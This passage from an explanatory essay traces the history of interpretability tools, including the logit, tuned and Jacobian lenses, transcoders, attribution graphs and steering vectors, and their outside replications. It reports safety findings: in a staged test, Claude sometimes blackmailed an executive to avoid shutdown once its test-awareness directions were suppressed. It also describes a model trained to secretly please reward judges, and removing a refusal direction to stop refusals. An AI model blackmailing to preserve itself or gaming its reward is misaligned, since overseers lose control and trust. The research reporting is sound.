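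Real models had a milder form of this problem. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave poor results on several newer open models. On two of these, BLOOM and OPT-125M, it often returned the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also favoured some tokens over others. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's own by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differ by only 0.0068 bits.

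Their remedy was to translate each layer's activations before applying the final step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$. Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The team tested this tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, and its predictions were consistently better than the logit lens's. They also used it to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model), often with near-perfect accuracy.

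Six of the eight authors were at EleutherAI, and the others were at the University of Toronto and the University of California, Berkeley. Two of the eight also belonged to the nonprofit FAR AI, and none listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. They credit nostalgebraist with the original method and mention that another group had proposed something similar at the same time.

Anthropic's version, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, came out in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also use one matrix per layer, but they calculate it from the model's own derivatives instead of training it. Suppose that a researcher slightly changes one number in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in a text. The change spreads through the later layers and alters the final-layer stream, both at that position and at later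 ones. A Jacobian matrix lists how much each number at the end changes for each number altered at the start. Gurnee and his co-authors average these matrices:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers every starting position $t$, every position $t'$ from $t$ to the end of the text, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word with its role in that particular prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves mainly the general tendency.

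The lens then applies the model's usual final step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that gives each token its score, and norm is the model's standard rescaling of the stream. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

A model with two numbers in its stream and two words in its vocabulary shows the difference. Let $W_U$ be the identity, so that the first number is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog", and leave out the rescaling. At some middle layer, $h = (3, 1)$. The logit lens reads these numbers as they stand and gives "cat" a probability of about 88%. But suppose that the later layers swap the two coordinates:

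$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (1, 3)$$

The J-lens now gives "dog" 88%. The activation is the same, but the J-lens accounts for what the rest of the model does with it.

Averaging weakens links that appear in only some prompts. Suppose a second prompt in the example has the same swap but also links each coordinate to itself with strength 0.4. Over the two prompts, these self-links average 0.2, and $Jh$ becomes $(1.6, 3.2)$, so "dog" still scores higher. A link of 0.4 found in only one of 1,000 prompts would average 0.0004.

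Anthropic's team used the lens to look for words that Claude was processing but not writing. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle-layer readings, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

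The J-space is the team's name for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that without the J-space Claude could still write fluently and recall facts but could do almost no multi-step reasoning. The researchers compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain which of a person's thoughts are available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

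The most practically important findings concern safety tests. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readings before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these words and related ones, the model sometimes blackmailed the executive.

They also tested a model that colleagues had trained to pursue the hidden aim of pleasing the automated judges used in training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's J-lens readings even when the question was ordinary arithmetic, but neither word appeared in the logit lens readings at the same positions.

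Anthropic's comparison of the three lenses is more favorable to the blog post's logit lens than to the tuned lens. Gurnee's team calls the J-lens a "principled refinement of the logit lens" and found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably and mostly in later layers. The tuned lens tended to skip the intermediate steps. On a prompt whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens showed "red" from well before the middle of the model. The tuned lens was trained to predict the final answer, and it did so best of the three, while the J-lens did so worst. Anthropic chose tests that suit its own purpose, which is finding intermediate steps. However, swapping J-lens directions also changed answers more often than swapping the other lenses' directions, a result that is harder to attribute to the choice of test.

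Anthropic credits the sources of its J-lens unusually fully. The method takes its premise from the logit lens and the idea of a correction for each layer from the tuned lens. Its averaged Jacobian resembles one that Hernandez and colleagues, mostly university researchers, used in 2023 to model single relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. All three sources came from outside the frontier labs, so outsiders developed this family of methods first, though only the logit lens came from someone unaffiliated.

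The J-lens beat both older lenses in the team's tests with as few as ten prompts, so computing power does not explain why Anthropic was the one to combine the existing ideas behind it. Those ideas were all public by the end of 2023, and open models were available to try them on. Anthropic contributed access to Claude, which made the blackmail experiment possible, and the idea of averaging over many contexts to find what a model is disposed to say. Without the earlier lenses, the team might still have thought of this, since local linear approximations of networks have a long history, but it would have had no obvious starting point. Anthropic soon released its code and a demonstration on open models so that outsiders could use the method, and several groups have since tried to replicate the results.

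### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The lenses show which words an activation is connected with, but not how the model computed the activation. Transcoders are a tool for studying that computation, and the labs played a larger part in their history than in that of the lenses.

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, uses its neurons to transform the information at each position. Researchers can train one sparse autoencoder on what goes into an MLP and another on what comes out, but the two sets of features are still connected through a very large number of neurons. Researchers can test the connection on one text at a time, but the result may not hold for other texts. A feature for Polish surnames might activate a later feature in one text but have no effect on it in another, and in a third text a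 feature for English surnames might activate that same later feature.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP itself with a wider network in which few units are active at once:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

They trained it to minimise

$$L = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

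This loss differs from a sparse autoencoder's only in its target, which is the MLP's output rather than its input $x$. The features therefore describe what the layer does to its input.

As in a sparse autoencoder, each feature has an encoder direction, $e$, and a decoder direction, $d$. An active feature adds a multiple of $d$ to the stream. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same position in the text, is

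$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text, since the second factor is fixed by the weights. For example, if $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $e_j = (1, 0.5)$, their product is 1, so feature $i$ contributes 2 to feature $j$ when a text activates it with strength 2, and 0.5 when the strength is 0.5. A researcher can therefore see that two features are strongly linked before finding a text that uses the link.

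The team tested this with nine blind case studies on GPT-2 small. They chose features at random and tried to work out what activated each one without reading the texts that did so. In one case they traced the feature back to earlier features and looked up which vocabulary items activated those, finding a semicolon, years such as 1973, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations, and reading the texts confirmed this. In a separate blind rating, they found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. The transcoders also did at least as well at preserving the model's predictions with few active features. However, the team had tuned one training setting for transcoders only, which may have favoured them.

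Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia. Neel Nanda, the third author, listed no affiliation but worked at Google DeepMind. Charitable and government grants funded the two students, and Yale provided the computing time. The work was therefore both academic and lab-mentored. The idea also had an earlier source at Anthropic. The three authors acknowledge that Adly Templeton and colleagues had already proposed it as "predicting future activations", and that another group had proposed it as "MLP stretchers", though neither had explored it in detail. They also thank Joshua Batson for a conversation that inspired them to look into transcoders. Templeton and Batson both co-authored the Anthropic work that followed.

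That work was Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced attribution graphs. Its main technical change was the cross-layer transcoder. In Dunefsky's version a feature helps to reproduce the output of one MLP. In Anthropic's, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

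Here $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output at layer $\ell$. This design gives much simpler graphs, because one feature can replace a series of similar ones in successive layers. The team trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features for Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the small model replaced all of that model's MLPs, the top prediction stayed the same in half of the test cases.

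Building a graph for a particular prompt takes several steps:

1. The researchers run the model on the prompt and record which transcoder features are active, typically about a hundred at each token.
2. They add correction terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that the substitute model gives exactly the same output on this prompt.
3. They hold fixed the attention patterns and the divisors that rescale the stream. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear.
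4. They draw a node for each active feature, input token, correction term and likely output token. The weight of the link from $s$ to $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by the strength of its connection to $t$.
5. They remove nodes and links with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The researchers then group similar features by hand, label them and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model. In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" had little influence in the graph. The team suspects that "National" works by changing where the model directs its attention,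 which neither this method nor Dunefsky's explains.

Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their graphs as "essentially the same" as Dunefsky's, extended to transcoders that cross layers. They point out that ordinary single-layer transcoders still give useful results and take less compute to train. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the software. Participants in the company's fellowship programme had built it with Decode Research, and outsiders then used it to repeat and extend the work.

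Who led on transcoders depends on whether leading means suggesting an idea or making it work. Anthropic employees were among the first to suggest them, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda were the first to explore them in detail and to show how to trace circuits with them. Anthropic then adopted their tracing method, credited them, and scaled it up. Batson was already discussing the idea, so his team at Anthropic would probably have tried it without the outside paper. The paper may have saved them little more than months of development and the risk of investing in an untested method.

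### Steering, refusal and personas

The lenses and transcoders are mainly for studying what happens inside a model, while steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. Nishant Subramani and colleagues, working outside the frontier labs, used the term "steering vectors" in 2022 for vectors that made a model produce a chosen sentence. They had to find each vector by optimisation.

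Alexander Turner, Lisa Thiergart and colleagues described a cheaper way in *Activation Addition* (2023). They ran GPT-2 XL on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the stream during a new prompt:

$$v = h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

With the method applied, the model gave an affectionate continuation to a prompt beginning "I hate you because". The method needs no training and only two short runs of the model. The project grew out of the MATS mentoring programme, and Turner joined Google DeepMind afterwards, so this work was done outside the labs.

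*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and six co-authors, applied the same kind of subtraction to safety training. They averaged a chat model's activations over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $r$. They then removed it from the stream wherever it occurred:

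$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

With $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (1, 2)$, the product $h \cdot r$ is 2.2, and subtracting $2.2r$ from $h$ gives $(-0.32, 0.24)$, which has no component along $r$. Across 13 open chat models, removing this direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Arditi was listed as independent, but the work was lab-mentored because Nanda supervised it and another co-author, Nina Panickssery, was at Anthropic.

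*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, extended the approach to character traits such as flattery and malice. A language model turned a written description of each trait into instructions that encouraged or discouraged it. The researchers then subtracted the average activations under the discouraging instructions from the average under the encouraging ones. They used the resulting vector to monitor shifts in a model's character and to predict which training data would cause them. They also found that adding an unwanted trait's vector during training made the model less likely to acquire the trait, because the training data no longer had to push the model in that direction.

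This is hard to describe as simply a lab adopting an outside method, because Chen and Arditi did the work as Anthropic Fellows, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The lab also contributed a wider range of uses, but it did not need to provide access to Claude because the experiments ran on open Qwen and Llama models. There is little doubt that the work is linked to the refusal paper, since Arditi worked on both.

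Anthropic now uses both operations routinely. Wes Gurnee's team steered Claude by adding J-lens directions to the residual stream and suppressed concepts by projecting their directions out, the same arithmetic as in the 2023 and 2024 papers. Gurnee co-authored the refusal paper while at MIT, so he may have brought the method to Anthropic, as Bricken did with sparse autoencoders.

### Models that answer questions about activations

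A J-lens reading is a list of single tokens, so a researcher who sees "prompt" and "injection" has to guess that they belong together. In another line of work, researchers train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in full English sentences.

*LatentQA* (2024), an academic project by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, set out the task. The researchers gave a model an instruction about how to behave and recorded its activations. They then inserted these activations into a second copy of the model and trained that copy to answer questions about the behaviour the instruction asked for. The second copy never saw the instruction, so it had to rely on the activations. Steinhardt had also been the last author of the tuned lens paper.

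An earlier version of the idea, *Patchscopes* (2024), needed no training. Researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University inserted an activation into a prompt that asked the model to describe it. This counts as lab work only if Google's other research groups are considered part of a frontier lab along with Google DeepMind.

*Activation Oracles* followed in December 2025. Its first author was Adam Karvonen, a lead author of *SAEBench*. His team took the LatentQA approach, which they credit by name, and trained on a much wider mix of tasks, aiming for a general tool that could handle questions and activations unlike those in its training. The tool could recover information trained into a model, including facts about invented people, even when that information did not appear in the model's input. Samuel Marks of Anthropic was the last author, and several other co-authors worked there, so this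 stage was at least lab-mentored.

By 2026 Anthropic's interpretability researchers were also using natural language autoencoders. These turn an activation into text instead of a list of feature values, then reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Their training goal is accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to write training questions and correct answers.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with this method on six cases of odd behaviour in Claude. An automated investigator used each tool to check a list of claims about what was happening inside the model. The results were similar in four cases. In the fifth, Claude had answered an English prompt in Russian. The investigator scored 9.9 with the autoencoder and 6.0 with the J-lens, which showed no sign of Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. In the sixth, which involved cheating on a task, the scores were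 10.0 and 4.5. But the researchers had written the claims from the autoencoder's results, which gave it an advantage. They also warn that such methods take far more compute than the J-lens and can produce fluent descriptions with no basis in the activations.

The evidence for outside influence is weaker for the later methods in this line. Karvonen's team explicitly built on LatentQA. Gurnee's team lists question-answering models and natural language autoencoders together as ways to describe activations in free text, which shows that Anthropic's researchers see them as related but not that one led to the other. An autoencoder with text in the middle could as easily have come from Anthropic's own years of work on sparse autoencoders.

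### The methods that nobody adopted

This section includes these four histories because each ended with a lab adopting the method. Tracing a well-known Anthropic paper back to its sources always turns up ideas that succeeded, since those are the ones a paper credits. The histories therefore show that outsiders can lead, but not how often they do.

We can't work out how often outsiders' methods succeed from the adopted ones alone. If outsiders had published 400 new interpretability methods between 2020 and 2025 and frontier labs had adopted four, the success rate would be 1%. If outsiders had published only ten, it would be 40%. A comparison with the labs would also need the labs' failures, which are harder to count because an experiment abandoned inside a company may leave no public trace, while a blog post that nobody follows up stays online.

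The literature on lenses shows a little of what success stories leave out. Gurnee's team cites two lenses as related work, a "future lens", which tries to read tokens further ahead, and a "backward lens", which applies the idea to the signals that update a model during training. University researchers had a leading part in both. The team did not use either to build the J-lens, but it did adopt another academic extension, which reads a model's weights in terms of its vocabulary. Even this is a favourable sample, because every method in it was prominent enough for Anthropic to cite.

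These methods also varied in how independent they were of the labs. Only the logit lens came from someone working without an institution. The tuned lens and LatentQA came from nonprofits and universities, and Turner's steering method came from a mentoring programme. Nanda was a senior author on the transcoders and refusal direction papers while he was at Google DeepMind. If lab-mentored work counts as the labs' own, those two are not outside successes, and neither is *Activation Oracles*.

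A fairer estimate would start from a list of methods chosen without regard to their success, such as every interpretability method posted on LessWrong or presented at one conference workshop in 2022. Someone could then count how many of them a frontier lab had used in its experiments, not just cited, by 2025, and do the same for methods that the labs published in 2022.

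## Outside replications and extensions of lab results

Outsiders also put a lot of work into methods the labs published first. They rebuild a method on open models, check whether it gives similar results there, and sometimes apply it to a question the lab had not studied. They began this kind of work on Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs and its 2026 J-lens within months of publication.

### Attribution graphs on open models

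Three groups soon built working versions of the graph method. The Anthropic Fellows' public software first supported Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, and later Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI wrote a separate library. Goodfire made an internal version and tried it on GPT-2. In August 2025, people from these organisations published a joint account with researchers from Google DeepMind and Decode Research, which runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia. In it, Lindsey and colleagues report that the rebuilt versions reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, though some parts of the graphs were uninterpretable or missing.

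The account is only partly an outside check, because Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who co-wrote Anthropic's original paper, were among its main contributors. The Fellows also built their software with lab mentors. EleutherAI's and Goodfire's versions are better evidence because each group wrote its own code.

One check used the Dallas prompt. Gemma-2-2B went through an intermediate "Texas" step, which matched the multi-step reasoning Anthropic had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma-2-2B is a fairly weak model, so a network doesn't need Claude's size or training to reason in two steps.

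Goodfire's results were less tidy. Its researchers gave GPT-2 the words "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Some features were active only for years ending in a number close to 11, and these held back smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Others promoted larger numbers whatever the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. An earlier study of the same task had found less narrow components. Goodfire's features are probably narrower because researchers train transcoders to use few features at a time.

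The groups also compared transcoder designs, because the cross-layer design that Anthropic preferred needs far more memory than the single-layer one. They trained several designs on GPT-2 with 100 million tokens, kept the sizes roughly equal, and tested them on 260 chosen prompts. Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of the influence on an answer that a graph traces back to the words of the prompt and not to correction terms:

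$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{I_{\text{words}}}{I_{\text{words}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

A score of 0.7 means that 30% of the influence comes from unexplained errors. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored best, even against single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, including on a small Llama model. The single-layer design was not dramatically worse, which is useful for a group with only a few graphics processors to know.

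The groups trained a set of transcoders further to bring the substitute model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. This reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also slightly lowered the replacement score, which measures how much the substitute explains of how GPT-2 arrives at its output, from 0.723 to 0.705.

More seriously, transcoders can break up geometric structure. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. In a simplified version, a model could represent the last digit of a number as an angle, with 36° for each unit. Seven is then at 252° and nine at 324°. These add up to 576°, a full turn plus 216°, which is the angle for six, the last digit of 16. Attribution graphs of addition instead show lookup features, each responding to particular combinations of inputs. Transcoder training rewards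 preserving information but not its geometry, so a transcoder can give the right output on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model stores numbers. Someone who saw only the graph might conclude that the model had memorised a table.

The choice of models also limited the findings. Small models often gave less striking examples than Haiku, and Lindsey and colleagues were still extending the tools to larger models.

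OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group, later extended Anthropic's method to cover part of the attention computation that the original graphs had left out. Its graphs add a second kind of node for attention and list the pairs of features that make the model attend from one position to another. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could draw these graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The idea may not have been new, since the August account already mentions a proposal to include attention, which nobody had then reproduced on an open model.

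### The J-lens on Qwen 3.6

Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the J-lens paper and published their reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda's review includes a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, which he and two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, carried out from an advance draft. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind, so the replication is independent of Anthropic but was still mentored by a researcher at a frontier lab.

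The team fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, where Anthropic had used 1,000. They left out the first four tokens of each prompt because the activations there were unusually large. They also had to write new test questions, since Anthropic's were too hard for a weaker model. The results were mixed:

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive effect |
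| Grouping of layers into distinct bands | Similar to Claude's, but less clean |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages; misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, though Nanda counts this as a success because the test allowed only one right answer |
| Facts that need two steps | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
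| Planning a rhyme; arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda thinks that mistakes by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures with rhyme and arithmetic. The result on two-step facts needs more explanation. Suppose that a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne, and that its direction for "Paris" is roughly its direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities:

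$$v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{France}} + v_{\text{capital}}$$

A researcher who replaces France with China adds $v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}}$ to the activations. If the model has already worked out "Paris", this gives

$$v_{\text{Paris}} + v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}} \approx v_{\text{China}} + v_{\text{capital}} \approx v_{\text{Beijing}}$$

Swapping out "France" would change the answer to Beijing even if the model never used "France" as an intermediate step. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer, so it is unlikely that Claude skipped that step. Nanda's team found the opposite in Qwen, but suspects that its own questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris. Their replication therefore neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's two-step result.

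The team also found Chinese tokens for "what does this mean" and "this sentence" in the J-lens readings of ambiguous text, a result Anthropic had not reported. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases like these. The tokens appeared, for example, at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", where the model has to work out that it is reading a song or a poem. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens' directions, the model more often missed puns and failed to continue rhymes. The evidence is thin because it comes from six hand-picked prompts, simply removing the directions had little effect, and the pushing may just have damaged the model. But the J-lens only finds concepts that have their own token, so it could miss the same concepts in a model with a mostly English vocabulary.

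Nanda accepts the main claim, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens partly reads it. He is less sure of the finer details and takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain. He also thinks the method is worth replicating on Gemini, which would mean another lab was adopting it.

### Home reproductions and a failure on GPT-2

Much smaller machines can run the experiments too. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the question about the animal that spins webs on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" was the J-lens's top word at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article made no swaps of its own, so it confirms that the word can be read from the model but not that the model uses it. It also includes a result from Anthropic's paper that the headlines left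 out. When Anthropic's team swapped one concept for another and asked various questions about it, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength.

*JLence* is a more thorough home reproduction, run on an Apple laptop with two Qwen and two Gemma models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It relied on a post describing the method and some results on small models, so several of the numbers it matches come from that post, not from Anthropic. It reports reproducing five of six main findings. On Gemma-2-9b, with a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, and the logit lens did so by layer 31. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together.

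The sixth finding, selectivity, did not reproduce. Selectivity is central to Anthropic's comparison with a global workspace because it separates deliberate reasoning from automatic processing. In Claude, swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answer about what language a passage was in, but the model kept writing in Spanish. In Gemma-2-9b, the swap also changed the model's writing to French. Removing the J-space directions lowered Gemma's multi-step reasoning score by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for random directions, so little of the damage was specific to the J-space. A control for the France swap also failed, because the answer about Germany changed from Berlin to Beijing.

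*JLence* attributes this to the size of the models, which is plausible, but its method for picking out the J-space was also simpler than Anthropic's, and that could be the cause instead. Running Anthropic's full procedure on the same Gemma model would help show which difference is responsible.

The clearest failure was on GPT-2. A self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 new prompts, checking how highly each ranked the token the model itself would choose next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the average rank it gave that token in the early layers from about 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

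This doesn't contradict Anthropic's main results. In Anthropic's own comparison, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the final answer, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that readings from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise. The GPT-2 prompts also didn't test for the unspoken intermediate steps that the J-lens is meant to find. A second test is harder to dismiss because fitting the J-lens takes later words into account, yet it also did worse at predicting the words one to five places further on. On GPT-2 medium, its disadvantage was larger for the later words than for the first.

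GPT-2 may be an unusually hard model on which any newer lens could improve on the logit lens. nostalgebraist devised the logit lens on GPT-2, and Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well there. *JLence* reports a similar pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens did better, agreeing with the model's final choice 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. The failure on GPT-2 therefore counts against using the J-lens on very small models, and against any claim that it is better at every layer of every model.

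### Later tests and extensions

By autumn, researchers were applying the lens to kinds of model that Anthropic's paper had not covered. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. These are a good test of the workspace idea because the brain's workspace depends on looping signals, which an ordinary transformer lacks. When the researchers removed a concept needed for the answer, an ordinary Qwen model still answered correctly in 72% of cases, and the looped models Ouro and Huginn in 71% and 61%. Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer in any of the three models. This is better evidence of specificity than *JLence* found, though it concerns single concepts and not the J-space as a whole.

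Looping also exposed a weakness in this kind of experiment. If the researchers removed one direction during an early pass, the next pass could rebuild it, so the removal seemed to have no effect. The effect appeared only when they removed ten directions at once. A researcher who tried removing only one would have wrongly concluded that the concept didn't matter there.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) covers nine open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families that take images as well as text. It finds a division into early, middle and late layers similar to the one Anthropic described in Claude. This supports the structural part of Anthropic's account across several developers' models, but it doesn't show that the middle layers serve the same function as Claude's.

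In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Cornell examine why the method works. They argue that the lens is biased towards "coherent features", directions along which a small disturbance grows strongly and in a similar way across the text. When they varied how coherent a task's features were, the lens's results changed as their theory predicted. If they are right, a concept could be important in a model even though the lens barely detects it. They take no position on whether coherent features form a global workspace. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, separate the lens's predictions of the next few words from its predictions of more distant concepts. They report that a modified version of the lens finds the correct intermediate concepts more often.

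Two smaller projects take up questions that Anthropic's paper left open. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for 24 stages in the training of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Anthropic had compared a model before and after its final phase of training, but the 24 stages let researchers look for when a workspace first appears. Pranav Viswanath studied what the network does outside the J-space. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, he split concept directions into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then added each part to the activations. The model denied noticing the outside part, but he reports that that part still had a causal effect. If this result holds up, a safety check that relied on the J-lens alone could miss influences on a model's behaviour.

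### Do outsiders only repeat?

Some of this work is plain repetition. In the week the paper came out, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced ready-made lenses for 36 open models in *Welcome to the J-Space*. Hobby projects such as *jspace lenses* and *jspace-lenses* added more, mostly for models easy to run at home. These files save other people time but contain no new idea. Lin and Chanin did notice, however, that swaps on smaller models easily overshoot and that changing fewer layers gives better results, which is practical knowledge that Anthropic needed less.

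Replicating a paper also takes little work now. Nanda reports that a coding agent, given the paper, did most of the replication fairly well, although he recommends checking its work. Fitting a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end processors, using only four prompts. Lin and colleagues describe a tool that directs coding agents to replicate interpretability papers. Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the field, built the tool and used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts across six open models. Because a person can now add a replication in a few days and work on something else for most of the year, the number of replications is a poor measure of how much outsiders depend on the labs' ideas.

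The usual argument for outside replication is that a lab cannot credibly check itself. Anthropic chose the prompts, measures and examples for its J-lens paper, and it has a commercial interest in claiming that it can read its models' reasoning. Its decision to invite outside reviews suggests that it partly accepts this argument. However, nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the blackmail experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outsiders can test the method but cannot test many of the claims that matter most for safety. Anthropic also chose the paper's reviewers, although Nanda works for a competitor and reported his failures openly.

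A failed replication on a small model is also hard to interpret, because the original could be wrong, the replication could contain a mistake, or the model could simply be too weak. Suppose a reader thinks that a finding about Claude is 80% likely to be right. Suppose also that a small model would show the effect half the time if the finding is right, and one time in ten if it is wrong. After a successful replication, the reader's confidence should rise to

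$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95$$

After a failed one, it should fall only to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.69$$

With these numbers, outsiders can do a lot to confirm a lab's result but little to overturn it. Failed replications would be more informative with larger open models, because it would be harder to blame the failure on a weak model.

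Restating a paper does not check its claims. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the J-space as the range of layers in which the J-lens works best, but Anthropic defines it in terms of activations within a single layer. Anyone who had tried to compute the J-space would have noticed the difference.

The ready-made lenses and most of the home reproductions only repeat lab results. OpenMOSS's treatment of attention, the experiments on looped models and the finding about broken geometry all changed what people know about the methods. These three extend Anthropic's ideas, so Anthropic still set the topic. They would count as leading if Anthropic or another lab built on them.

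### Did a replication change a lab's plans?

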